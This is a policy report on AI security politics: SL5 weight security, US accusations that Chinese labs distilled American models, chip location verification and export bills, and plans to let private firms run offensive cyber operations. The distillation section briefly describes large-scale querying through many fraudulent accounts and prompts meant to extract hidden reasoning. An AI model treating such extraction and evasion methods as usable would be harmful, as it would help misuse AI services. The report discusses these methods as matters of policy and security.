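Much of the cost of a secure site is the same for small companies as for large ones. If the cheapest acceptable facility cost $100 million, that would be 0.2 per cent of the price of Huang's gigawatt datacentre, but more than GPT-4 cost to train. A rule that applied to every developer could therefore put small ones out of business while barely affecting Google.

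RAND left open-weight models out of its scale because anyone can download them, so there is no point in guarding one copy. Gekker and colleagues suggest that governments might tie permission to deploy a model to its developer's security level. If that applied to all capable models, it would effectively ban releasing their weights, and companies that sell access to closed models would lose their free competitors. Some users would probably turn to Chinese models instead. Prominent American developers already build products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026).

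If a model's weights could help a hostile state break into power stations, someone still has to guard them, even if that means paid work for Irregular, which tests the security, and one fewer competitor for OpenAI. RAND first asks whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it. Strict rules that covered only models shown to be dangerous would leave most small developers alone and would be harder for companies to use against rivals.

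### Why companies may do too little

AI companies mostly buy protection rather than sell it, so they have reason to play threats down.

Security slows research. The SL5 draft would require a company to test and sign all code before it ran near the weights, and would limit how much data could leave the building electronically. Training one model across several sites might become impossible. The RAND experts disagreed most about the upper-level measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen or fewer, but others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

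A company that accepts these delays while its rivals do not may fall behind. One former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company's leaders knew about the danger but "don't care", because they expected at most a slap on the wrist for bad security and would lose the race if they slowed down. He added that this was a guess, but his reasoning applies to any company in a close race. A rule that binds every competitor would remove the disadvantage of being careful, and his reasoning is a better argument for such a rule than any a security vendor could make.

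### The distillation accusations

A company that secures its weights to SL5 could still lose much of their value through distillation, in which another developer asks a strong model questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. This requires only the access that any customer has.

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an "industrial scale". The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They sent millions of requests to the models, spread over many accounts and intermediaries to avoid detection, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to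 The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's development.

The government took up a complaint that American companies had already made. In February 2026, Anthropic said three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made similar accusations, and a White House memo followed in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Just Security traces the evidence to 2024, when researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI. Much of the early evidence therefore came from companies with a stake in the matter.

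There is independent evidence that distillation happens. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model to help train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. It is unsurprising that they published this openly, since distillation is common and not in itself illegal. Elon Musk testified in court this year that his company, xAI, had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent.

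It is much less certain how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that DeepSeek accounted for only 150,000 of the exchanges Anthropic counted, under one per cent, yet makes some of China's best models. That comparison leaves out whatever DeepSeek took from other American companies, and the September advisory says it also used models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

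Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that copied answers are most useful for giving a model a start in an unfamiliar subject, and that most of the improvement after that comes from a long process of further training. The advisory lists Anthropic's Fable 5 among the models that Moonshot used for its Kimi series, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected even the recent Kimi K3. Lambert has a stake too, because he works on open models, which limits on distillation could hurt.

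American companies gain a good deal if the public thinks of distillation as theft. Sanctions could remove cheaper competitors. The advisory also says that DeepSeek's reported training cost of 5.6 million dollars left out the cost of the data it had taken, a claim that helps American companies explain to investors why their own models cost so much more. The companies would gain most from a legal right to control what others do with a model's answers. Sokhansanj finds little basis for one in current law, because copyright does not protect text that a machine wrote by itself, and an answer that any customer can get is hardly a trade secret. A new right would also let companies forbid others to train on their models' answers, even though they trained those models on other people's writing, which OpenAI and Google had asked the White House for the freedom to do.

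Sokhansanj acknowledged that the trade secret argument would be stronger if copiers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but wrote in July that there was no evidence of this. The September advisory describes prompts designed to extract that reasoning. If they worked, the companies now have a stronger legal case. Fraudulent accounts are a better target, because a company that uses false identities to get around a ban may be breaking computer-crime law regardless of what it does with the model's answers. Targeting the fraud would protect American companies without giving them ownership of their models' output.

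One of the agencies' recommendations is that AI companies quietly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. The Next Web notes that a customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing why.

### Security as a reason to build faster

The US government invokes national security to speed up datacentre construction. Trump's Action Plan called for high-security datacentres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. An order he signed the same day offered faster federal permits to large datacentre projects, and protecting national security was one way a project could qualify.

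The argument is reasonable for a guarded site that runs military AI, but weaker for an ordinary datacentre that serves office chatbots. Building quickly can also make a site less secure. Harris and Harris warn that American datacentres depend on Chinese-made components, some of which could hide tools for spying or sabotage, and that moving production to the United States would take years. A developer who took that warning seriously might build more slowly.

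In November 2026 American voters backed limits on datacentres in a series of local ballots. Faster federal permits do not override local planning rules, so companies that win over Washington with a security argument may gain little in a county that has voted for limits. The federal government can offer its own land instead, as both Biden and Trump have done. Companies that keep losing local votes will have more reason to ask for federal land and to call their projects vital to national defence.

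### How independent the advice is

Irregular has the most to gain for its size, since the advice would create demand for its main service. Anthropic and OpenAI could save far more money if the public paid for their security, but they would also have to follow rules that slow them down. Their security chiefs helped write the SL5 draft, and so gave some advice against their employers' interest. They risked little by doing so, though, because the draft aims only to make SL5 available to companies that choose it.

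The SL5 draft's disclosure is fairly good. It names the employers of most of its contributors, but its description of the task force does not name any funders.

There is less support from people without a stake than the number of documents suggests. Irregular's leaders helped to write both the 2024 RAND report and the 2026 agenda, and two of them contributed to the SL5 draft. Phil Venables, a former Google security chief who is now a partner at the investment firm Ballistic Ventures, advised on all three. The documents agree partly because the same few specialists worked on them. But RAND's own researchers do not sell security products, and neither do the members of Congress from both parties who wanted the NSA to act. Congress would probably have ordered the NSA's guidance without any help from vendors, because foreign spies are interested in AI companies.

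Commercial interest explains more of the campaign against distillation. The fraud is real, but the companies that reported it would benefit most if it were treated as theft. Fudan University in Shanghai, which is not neutral either, sees the campaign as meant to protect America's competitive position. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who made the accusation in April, has also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

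## Tracking AI chips after sale: Nvidia, Anthropic and Congress

Distillation makes it easier for Chinese developers to build a strong model, but they still need thousands of advanced chips to build and run one, and Nvidia designs most of the best chips. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep those chips out of China with export controls, which ban the sale of certain goods to certain countries or require a licence for it. Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, and Anthropic wants the US government to stop it. Both companies argue that their position is better for security, and both would probably profit if the government adopted it.

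Some chips reach China regardless of the rules. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia had previously said it had no evidence of this. Congress is now close to requiring chipmakers to track the chips they sell.

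### How to check where a chip is

The cheapest kind of chip location verification relies on the speed of light. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server checks the signature and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a chip in southern Malaysia answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, it must be within 200 kilometres of the server. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take almost 20 milliseconds.

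A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one may only reflect a busy network or an indirect cable route. A smuggler could not hide a chip in China by leaving a relay in Malaysia, because forwarding the server's request to China would take extra time. He would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a decoy, which is difficult, or disconnect the chip from the internet, which is easy. A chip that stops replying might be in China, in a warehouse or broken, and somebody would have to go and look. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

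Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, could also report the chip's identity and condition, or refuse to run the chip without a fresh permit from the maker. A permit system would make smuggled chips useless, but anyone who stole the power to withhold permits could shut down a hospital's or a bank's computers. In August 2025 Nvidia argued that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). This is a good objection to remote shutdown, but a much weaker one to a timed reply, which cannot turn anything off.

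Inspectors can also visit a datacentre and compare serial numbers with sales records, but this shows them only what is there that day and little about what will be there later. The blogger Laiba Rehman (not the RAND researcher of that surname) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that a company with advance notice can move things around before the inspectors arrive. Nvidia's own visits to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, were inconclusive. Huang told senators that Megaspeed seemed not to want the inspectors to look at some of the boxes. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, but Huang still says he does not believe that it diverted chips to China.

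None of these methods shows who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia over the internet, and the chips pass every location check because they have not moved. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tried to close this gap with a rule on remote access. It also required companies to get a licence before exporting advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

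Timed replies require only software and a few servers from the seller, while inspections require trained staff at every site. Losing customers could cost the seller more than either. Some of the lost customers would be smugglers, but honest buyers may also dislike having an American company monitor their equipment. A sales executive at an Nvidia reseller with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that the new licensing rules were "another hurdle" for customers who had already passed background checks.

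### How Nvidia won approval to sell to China

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened AI chip, to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company it would need a licence to sell even the H20 there. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued against the restriction in public and directly to Trump, and in July the administration said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a considerably stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent.

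Khawam (2026) writes in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that the administration had upended a bipartisan consensus on keeping the most advanced chips from China. Nvidia's lobbying is one likely reason. But the United States also needed rare-earth magnets, a market China dominates, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the H20 decision was part of a trade deal over the magnets. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, already believed that the world should use American chips, and the payments gave the government a financial interest in the sales. Outsiders cannot tell how much Huang influenced the decision.

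The immediate threat to Nvidia in Congress was the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and certain other countries. The Senate included it in its version of the 2026 defence bill in October 2025. Microsoft supported it publicly, and Amazon's cloud division did so privately, The Wall Street Journal reported. Both buy huge numbers of AI chips, so they would have benefited from priority access.

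Nvidia said the bill addressed a problem that did not exist, because the company was not depriving American customers to supply anyone else. If that was true, the priority rule would rarely have blocked a sale and would mostly have meant extra paperwork for Nvidia. Nvidia still lobbied, with White House backing, to have the measure removed, Faisal writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The Senate passed the final defence bill without it by 77 votes to 20, and Trump signed it the next day, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *ICYMI* (2025).

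The White House's opposition probably mattered more than any lobbyist's visit, because congressional leaders needed the president's signature on a bill that funds the armed forces. Nvidia might therefore have got the result it wanted mainly by persuading Trump and his advisers, which leaves few public records.

### What one rule is worth

In May 2025 Nvidia told investors that the first H20 rule, in April, had cost it 4.5 billion dollars in one quarter, for chips and parts it could no longer use. Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the GAIN AI Act, later told Huang that Nvidia had spent 5 million dollars lobbying against that bill. If that was Nvidia's whole lobbying budget for the year, the loss was 900 times as large, and a year's lobbying would be worth the money if it raised the chance of avoiding such a loss by about a tenth of a percentage point.

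But the rule change led to few sales. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about 50 million dollars' worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025. If it kept half of that as profit, it made 25 million, which is five times Banks's figure but a tiny fraction of what it had lost. Faisal writes that Nvidia has since stopped selling the licensed H200 and told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned 2.4 billion dollars there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

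Losing H20 sales to China was also unusually expensive for Nvidia, because it had made the chip for that market and could not easily sell it elsewhere. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell its newer Blackwell processors to American companies instead, so blocking Blackwell sales to China might cost it little at first. Nvidia worries more that Chinese programmers will get used to chips from Huawei, its main Chinese rival, and never come back.

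### Three bills and a defence act

| Bill | What it would require | For | Against | On 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before China | Banks, Elizabeth Warren, Microsoft, Amazon | Nvidia, the White House | Congress left it out of the 2026 defence act |
| Chip Security Act | The Commerce Department makes exporters use some means of checking that chips have not gone to a banned destination | Members of both parties, conservative policy groups | The chipmakers' trade association, the White House | In the negotiated 2027 defence bill, not yet law |
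| AI Overwatch Act | No sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and a 30-day review by Congress of licences for other advanced chips | Banks, Warren, conservative policy groups | The White House | In the negotiated 2027 defence bill, not yet law |

The 2027 bill also includes the MATCH Act, which restricts sales of chipmaking machines and so mostly affects equipment makers such as the Dutch company ASML. Negotiators released the bill's text late on 8 December, and both chambers still need to hold final votes, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Techkoll cites a Bloomberg report that Congress expects to pass the bill within days.

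Congress modelled the licence review in the AI Overwatch Act on the process it has used for arms sales since 1976. According to FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill, the Commerce Department would send a proposed licence to Congress, which could block it with a joint resolution. This would give Congress limited power, because the president can veto a joint resolution and Congress has never stopped an arms sale with one. The 18-month ban would be a stronger limit, because an administration could not bargain it away in trade talks, but Nvidia may be selling a much better chip by the time it expires.

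The Chip Security Act leaves more to officials. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted by Rehman, would accept software, firmware, hardware or "periodic" inspections. The Commerce Department would choose among these and have a year to impose the requirement. A company's own attestation could also count, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The strictness of the checks would therefore depend on officials, who could demand timed replies from every chip or, to spare Nvidia trouble, accept a signed form. Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadline, but offers no evidence.

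The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, said in March 2026 that tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". He said Nvidia never put it in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine. Foster's account alone doesn't prove that Nvidia misled anyone, but the company was already offering customers a location service.

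The three measures had been gaining support for months. In July they were already heading for the Senate's defence bill, according to an article reposted by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026). The White House was still opposed in August, Semafor reported, but three conservative groups, Heritage Action, American Compass and the Foundation for American Innovation, were pressing House leaders to keep the measures in the defence legislation.

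In November, news outlets reported that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, a former head of Megaspeed, which US officials are investigating over smuggling. Some officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang says he gave her no confidential information and did not believe she was a spy. He resigned, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump called him twice while he was out of the job.

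On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, publicly backed the bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He was the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed. The scandal may have persuaded him or made delay embarrassing, but it cannot explain why so many of his colleagues had agreed by July.

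### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia announced its location service in December 2025 and promised that it had no kill switch. The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, uses server data and signal delays to estimate where chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It is free and was at first optional, so it was least likely to be running on smuggled chips, whose holders have no reason to report their location.

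On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified, Nvidia said it would require the software at "neoclouds" outside the United States. These are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia gave no start date. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as xAI installed when it opened its Memphis datacentre in 2024, so it reaches only a small share of the chips Nvidia has sold.

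Nvidia's voluntary tracking tool briefly helped the company argue that a law was unnecessary, but it probably hurt the industry's case. Once Nvidia was tracking 100,000 chips, its trade association could hardly keep saying that tracking might be infeasible. The tool also lets the Commerce Department impose a rule sooner, because the technology already exists.

Nvidia could still benefit if the department adopted Fleet Intelligence as the standard way to comply. Nvidia would then check its own exports with its own software, which is a problem if it would rather not find a large customer breaking the rules. Smaller chipmakers would have to build an equivalent or adopt a competitor's. A mandate would bring customers to independent toolmakers such as Lucid Computing, a start-up that sells location checks, unless exporters could comply using Nvidia's free software. Requiring an outside body to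 run the servers and examine the results would cost more but make the checks more reliable.

### The case for selling and the case against

According to Techkoll, Huang argues that China should be able to buy earlier generations of American chips so that it stays dependent on American technology. The argument has some merit. Programmers who learn Nvidia's software tend to stay with it, and revenue from chip sales helps fund Nvidia's next design. A total ban would also give Huawei a huge protected market.

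The weakness of this argument is that China's government wants its own chip industry whatever Washington allows. It discouraged purchases of the H20 just when Nvidia had won permission to sell it. Huang has also said that the Chinese military is unlikely to depend on American technology. If Chinese generals avoid American chips because Washington could cut off the supply, China's leaders have the same reason to end the whole economy's reliance on them. Chinese companies may be less cautious than generals, so they could depend on American chips even if the military does not, but that dependence would probably be temporary.

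Anthropic argues that computing power limits what Chinese developers can do. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, made a similar point in 2024, when he told an interviewer that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Fewer chips would mean fewer experiments, less capacity to serve customers and fewer AI agents for hacking or weapons research. But Chinese models have kept improving under the controls, helped by smuggled chips, rented computing, efficient engineering and, to a disputed extent, distillation. The controls slow Chinese developers without stopping them, and they give Chinese chipmakers a stronger reason to catch up.

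Both companies have also made bad arguments. In April 2025 Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and shipped them with live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales". Chinese customs officers had reported both kinds of case, but they had found small computer parts, not the heavy servers that run today's AI. Huang's testimony has since settled the larger point in Anthropic's favour.

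At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. On the public evidence, the comparison exaggerates the threat. A nuclear weapon can destroy a city on the day it arrives, while a shipment of H200 chips lets a country that already has capable AI train and run more of it. That added capability may still be a good reason to refuse the sale.

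China has objected that the American bills threaten global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Vietnam Star reported that Chinese officials had also warned Nvidia not to put tracking features in its chips. Beijing has an obvious interest in uninspected imports, but most governments would be uneasy if equipment in their datacentres sent information to a foreign company.

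### Using the same tools to check a treaty

That unease would matter more if Washington and Beijing ever agreed to limit the most powerful AI. If they capped the computing power used to train a single model, for example, each would need to know where the other's large groups of chips were and what those chips were doing. Timed replies could help locate the chips, and firmware that kept a tamper-proof record of each chip's work might help show what they were doing.

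A system built for American export law would be a poor fit, because an American company would hold the keys and run the servers. China would in effect be showing its rival where its datacentres are in real time, which would help anyone planning to sabotage them. The United States would have the same objection to a system run by Huawei. A workable version would need servers under joint or neutral control, designs that both sides could take apart and examine, and inspectors with the right to visit, as in nuclear arms control. It would also need a way to find chips that were never in the system, perhaps from satellite images and records of power use.

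Chipmakers would have a say in how chips are tracked after sale, since only they could add the necessary features. If Nvidia's software became the American standard, Nvidia would have an advantage in any later negotiation over an international one. Governments that want a neutral system would do better to fund its design before they need it.

### Four tests with money on both sides

Nvidia's potential gain is the easiest to estimate because the company has reported what one rule cost it. Anthropic's could also be large, but it depends on how many customers would otherwise choose a Chinese model and how far a chip shortage would hold those models back. Anthropic's investors also complicate the estimate. Amazon and Google, two of the largest, design AI chips that compete with Nvidia's, and Nvidia itself agreed in November 2025 to invest up to 10 billion dollars in Anthropic.

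Both companies' products are well known, so their financial stakes are mostly public. Nvidia did worse at disclosing relevant facts. If Foster's account is right, Nvidia let its trade association cast doubt on something Nvidia knew it could do. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports that Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang began in late 2024 and lasted at least a year. For much of 2025, then, he was arguing about export controls without the public knowing of his personal tie to an executive at one of the customers in question.

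Amodei took some risk when he attacked Nvidia's exports at Davos, two months after Nvidia had promised to invest in Anthropic. Anthropic also stopped serving Chinese-owned companies in September 2025 and said this would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. That decision is better evidence of sincerity than a speech, although keeping Claude from Chinese competitors also protects Anthropic's business. Nvidia now says it trusts Congress to decide which chips may go to "countries of concern and in what quantities", and it supports giving American and allied customers first access, which was the aim of the GAIN AI Act. It took these positions when the bills were close to passing and its chief executive was in trouble, so they are weak evidence of what it would choose freely.

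Among people with no evident stake, the limits have much more support than Nvidia does. FDD Action lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors of the Senate's AI Overwatch Act. The conservative groups that wrote to House leaders were opposing a Republican White House, and nothing suggests that they stood to profit from selling chips or chatbots. Washington also began restricting chip sales in October 2022, five months before Anthropic released Claude. Congress could easily have reached its present position without Anthropic, but the 2025 approvals are hard to imagine without Nvidia's influence, even if rare-earth magnets were also a factor.

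## Opening US offensive cyber operations to private firms

*Superintelligence Strategy* advised the United States to build up its ability to sabotage rivals' AI projects, partly by hacking them, but the American military is short of people with the skills to do this. In 2026 the Trump administration and a Senate committee both moved to let private firms carry out offensive cyber operations, in which they would break into, disrupt or damage someone else's computer systems on behalf of a state. The new measures concern criminals and foreign networks in general, not AI projects, but a firm that learns to break into one kind of network could later offer to break into another.

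### What contractors may and may not do

Most of the work in a cyber operation comes before any damage is done. Operators first have to find a way into the target's network, which can take months or years. Then they keep their access secret, map the network and prepare a tool for the effect they want, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* (2026). A routine software update may lock them out, so they have to keep checking their access. They may wait years for the order to attack, and it may never come.

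Contractors already supply much of what US cyber operators use, including exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. But contractors do not do the "hands-on-keyboard" hacking of adversaries, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Contractors at the Keyboard?* (2026). Only uniformed personnel may do that, even when a contractor wrote the exploit. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* describes a slightly less clear division, since some firms have long had contracts to provide access or effects within their own infrastructure. Companies also act against criminals on their own account. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, for example, uses legal action to dismantle criminals' infrastructure.

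The main legal barrier is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation and lets victims sue. The Act exempts "lawfully authorized" investigative, protective and intelligence work by government agencies. *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay, 2026) notes that no court has decided whether this exemption covers a company working for an agency. The exemption almost certainly does not cover a company acting alone.

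A government that wants contractors to hack for it can either change the law or control the contractors so tightly that a court would probably treat the hacking as the government's own. Neither approach protects a company from foreign law. Britain's Computer Misuse Act, for example, applies to an American firm that breaks into a server in London.

### From a budget line to a presidential memorandum

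The idea predates the present administration. A 2017 House bill would have given companies a legal defence for some kinds of counterattack, but officials at the NSA and the Justice Department were sceptical. In 2023 a draft of the annual defence act proposed a three-year trial in which contractors would fill "critical" jobs, including network operations and tool development, in Cyber Command, the military's hacking force (Inside Government Contracts, *Key Cyber Security and Software Security Provisions of the House and Senate*, 2023).

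The 2025 budget law, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, then provided $1 billion for offensive cyber operations. Cooper and colleagues note that the administration also cut about $1.2 billion from civilian cyber defence and about a third of the staff of the agency responsible for it. Firms could therefore expect more government business from selling hacking tools and less from protecting civilian agencies.

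By December 2025, industry officials had seen a draft of a new national cyber strategy, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* (2025). The five-page final version came out on 6 March 2026. It promised to "unleash the private sector" by rewarding companies that find and disrupt the networks of America's adversaries, according to Paul, Weiss' *White House Establishes Program to Allow Private Sector to Engage*. The strategy did not specify the incentives or authorise any company to hack anyone.

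Later that month the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, played the promise down. He said he was not talking about companies "engaging in a cyber offensive campaign", according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration isn’t pushing companies to conduct cyber offense*. He wanted them to share what they saw on their networks so that the government could respond. Five months later Trump signed a memorandum that lets companies do the hacking themselves, which goes well beyond sharing information. Either the policy changed or Cairncross had chosen his words very narrowly. He could argue that these are still government operations, because officials must approve each one.

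| Measure | What it would let companies do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 budget law | Nothing new, but provides a billion dollars for offensive operations | Law |
| National cyber strategy, March 2026 | Nothing yet. Promises incentives to disrupt adversaries' networks | Published policy |
| Senate draft of the 2027 defence act, June 2026 | Gain and keep access to foreign networks under Cyber Command's direction, but do no damage | Approved by a Senate committee, not law |
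| Letters of marque bills, 2025 and July 2026 | Act against cybercriminals under a presidential licence | Introduced, not law |
| Presidential memorandum, 12 August 2026 | Spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups, with written approval for each operation | Signed, but pay and legal protection unresolved in October |

The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would set up a trial in which contractors use their own equipment to get into foreign systems. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate in June by 18 votes to 9, MeriTalk reported. The vote covered the whole 1.15 trillion dollar bill, so it shows little about what senators thought of the trial. The trial will become law only if it is in the final version of the defence act, the same bill that contains the chip measures.

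The trial stops short of damage, but it covers most of the work in an offensive operation, which is getting into a network and staying there. This is probably also better business for contractors, because they must be paid every month to maintain access, whereas the government may order an attack once or not at all.

Letters of marque were licences that let private ships attack and capture enemy vessels in wartime, and the US Constitution still allows Congress to issue them. The *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act*, which the Arizona Republican David Schweikert introduced in 2025, would let the president license private citizens to seize the "person and property" of cybercriminals abroad. The *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act* followed in July 2026. These bills go furthest because a privateer acts under a general licence, while a contractor under the August memorandum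 needs approval for each operation.

### How the August programme would work

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) puts the programme under two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. A company must first pass vetting and sign a contract with one of the departments. It can then collect information about a criminal group, including from private businesses and public agencies it has commercial agreements with. It uses this information to propose an operation, which the directors must review and approve in writing before the company acts.

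The company may then spy on the group, or manipulate, disrupt or destroy its systems. The directors may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people or to count as a use of force under international law. If the company finds that it has hit an American's computer by mistake, it must stop and report this immediately.

Some of the safeguards are weaker than they look. Under the memorandum, the departments may, but need not, require a company to put up a bond of at least $1 million, which it would forfeit if it broke its contract. Part of the procedure for choosing targets is in a classified annex. The directors must report on the programme by February 2027 and every year after that, but only to two White House officials, and Congress and the public have no right to the report.

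The entry rules could also favour certain firms. The memorandum calls for "proven performance of cyber operations", but until now only the government could legally carry out most such operations. Firms that already work for Cyber Command or have hired its former operators are probably best placed to meet this standard. The memorandum also requires officials to leave room for "smaller, more agile companies", but this would help a start-up staffed by former operators more than a newcomer without such ties.

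The directors had 60 days, until 11 October, to write the operating procedures. Four days after the deadline, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still laying the groundwork and had not decided how to pay or protect companies.

### Who wants the work

Twenty, a start-up that uses AI to automate hacking, won a Cyber Command contract in 2025 worth up to $12.6 million. Its investors include the venture capital firm General Catalyst and In-Q-Tel, the CIA-backed fund that Gilman Louie once ran. A company that only sells hacking tools is limited by the number of government staff available to use them. If it can also run the operations, its sales can grow with the number of targets, which is the kind of growth venture investors look for.

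Joe Lin, co-founder and chief executive of Twenty, argues that cyber operations escalate less than people once thought. His company would earn more if officials worried less about escalation. There is some historical support for his view, since governments have hacked each other for decades and no such operation is known to have started a war. But governments ran most of those operations and could hold back when a crisis became dangerous, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if dozens of companies were doing the hacking.

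Charles Moore, a retired general and former deputy commander of Cyber Command, has also argued for a larger private role. He is now a visiting professor at Vanderbilt University, where he wrote a report with Brett Goldstein, a colleague who used to run the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service. Moore told Breaking Defense that contractors working on their own equipment could use a new tool immediately, without "a lengthy requirements and acquisitions process". Shyam Sankar of Palantir makes a similar complaint about how the Pentagon buys software. Moore hopes that contractors will eventually carry out attacks as well, under Cyber Command's control, and several people told Breaking Defense that industry is ready.

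The main argument for using contractors is that China has far more hackers. Some experts put its advantage at ten to one. Breaking Defense cites no study for this figure, and headcount is a poor measure of skill, but Cyber Command's shortage of operators is well known. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher with no evident stake, said that the military "clearly can't" get into every network a president might one day want to attack, and that contractors seemed to be a way to do it.

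Contractors would add less capacity than their supporters suggest if they hired their staff from the military. An operator who leaves Cyber Command for a higher salary at a start-up and does the same job under contract costs the government more without increasing the number of operators. Contractors would help more if they could recruit skilled people who would never join the armed forces, or if their software let each person manage many more targets, as Twenty is trying to do.

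### Why other security companies hesitate

Security companies disagree about whether they want this work. Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security firm Veracode, has no interest in taking part, according to WNYC's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals*. He fears that a company targeting a criminal's datacentre could disable a hospital's servers. Stacy O'Mara of the security company Armadin is waiting to see what legal protection the government offers. Paul Rosenzweig, a consultant who was a homeland security official under George W. Bush, called the programme "not an incomparably bad idea, but it's a bad idea".

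Liability is the most common worry. According to Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack?*, the memorandum appears to protect companies from federal prosecution but not from civil claims over collateral damage. Cooper and colleagues add that a company could lose its insurance cover, and that a publicly traded company might have to decide whether investors have a right to know about a secret operation. CSIS reports that companies also fear for their employees' safety, particularly if the government sends them after Mexican drug cartels.

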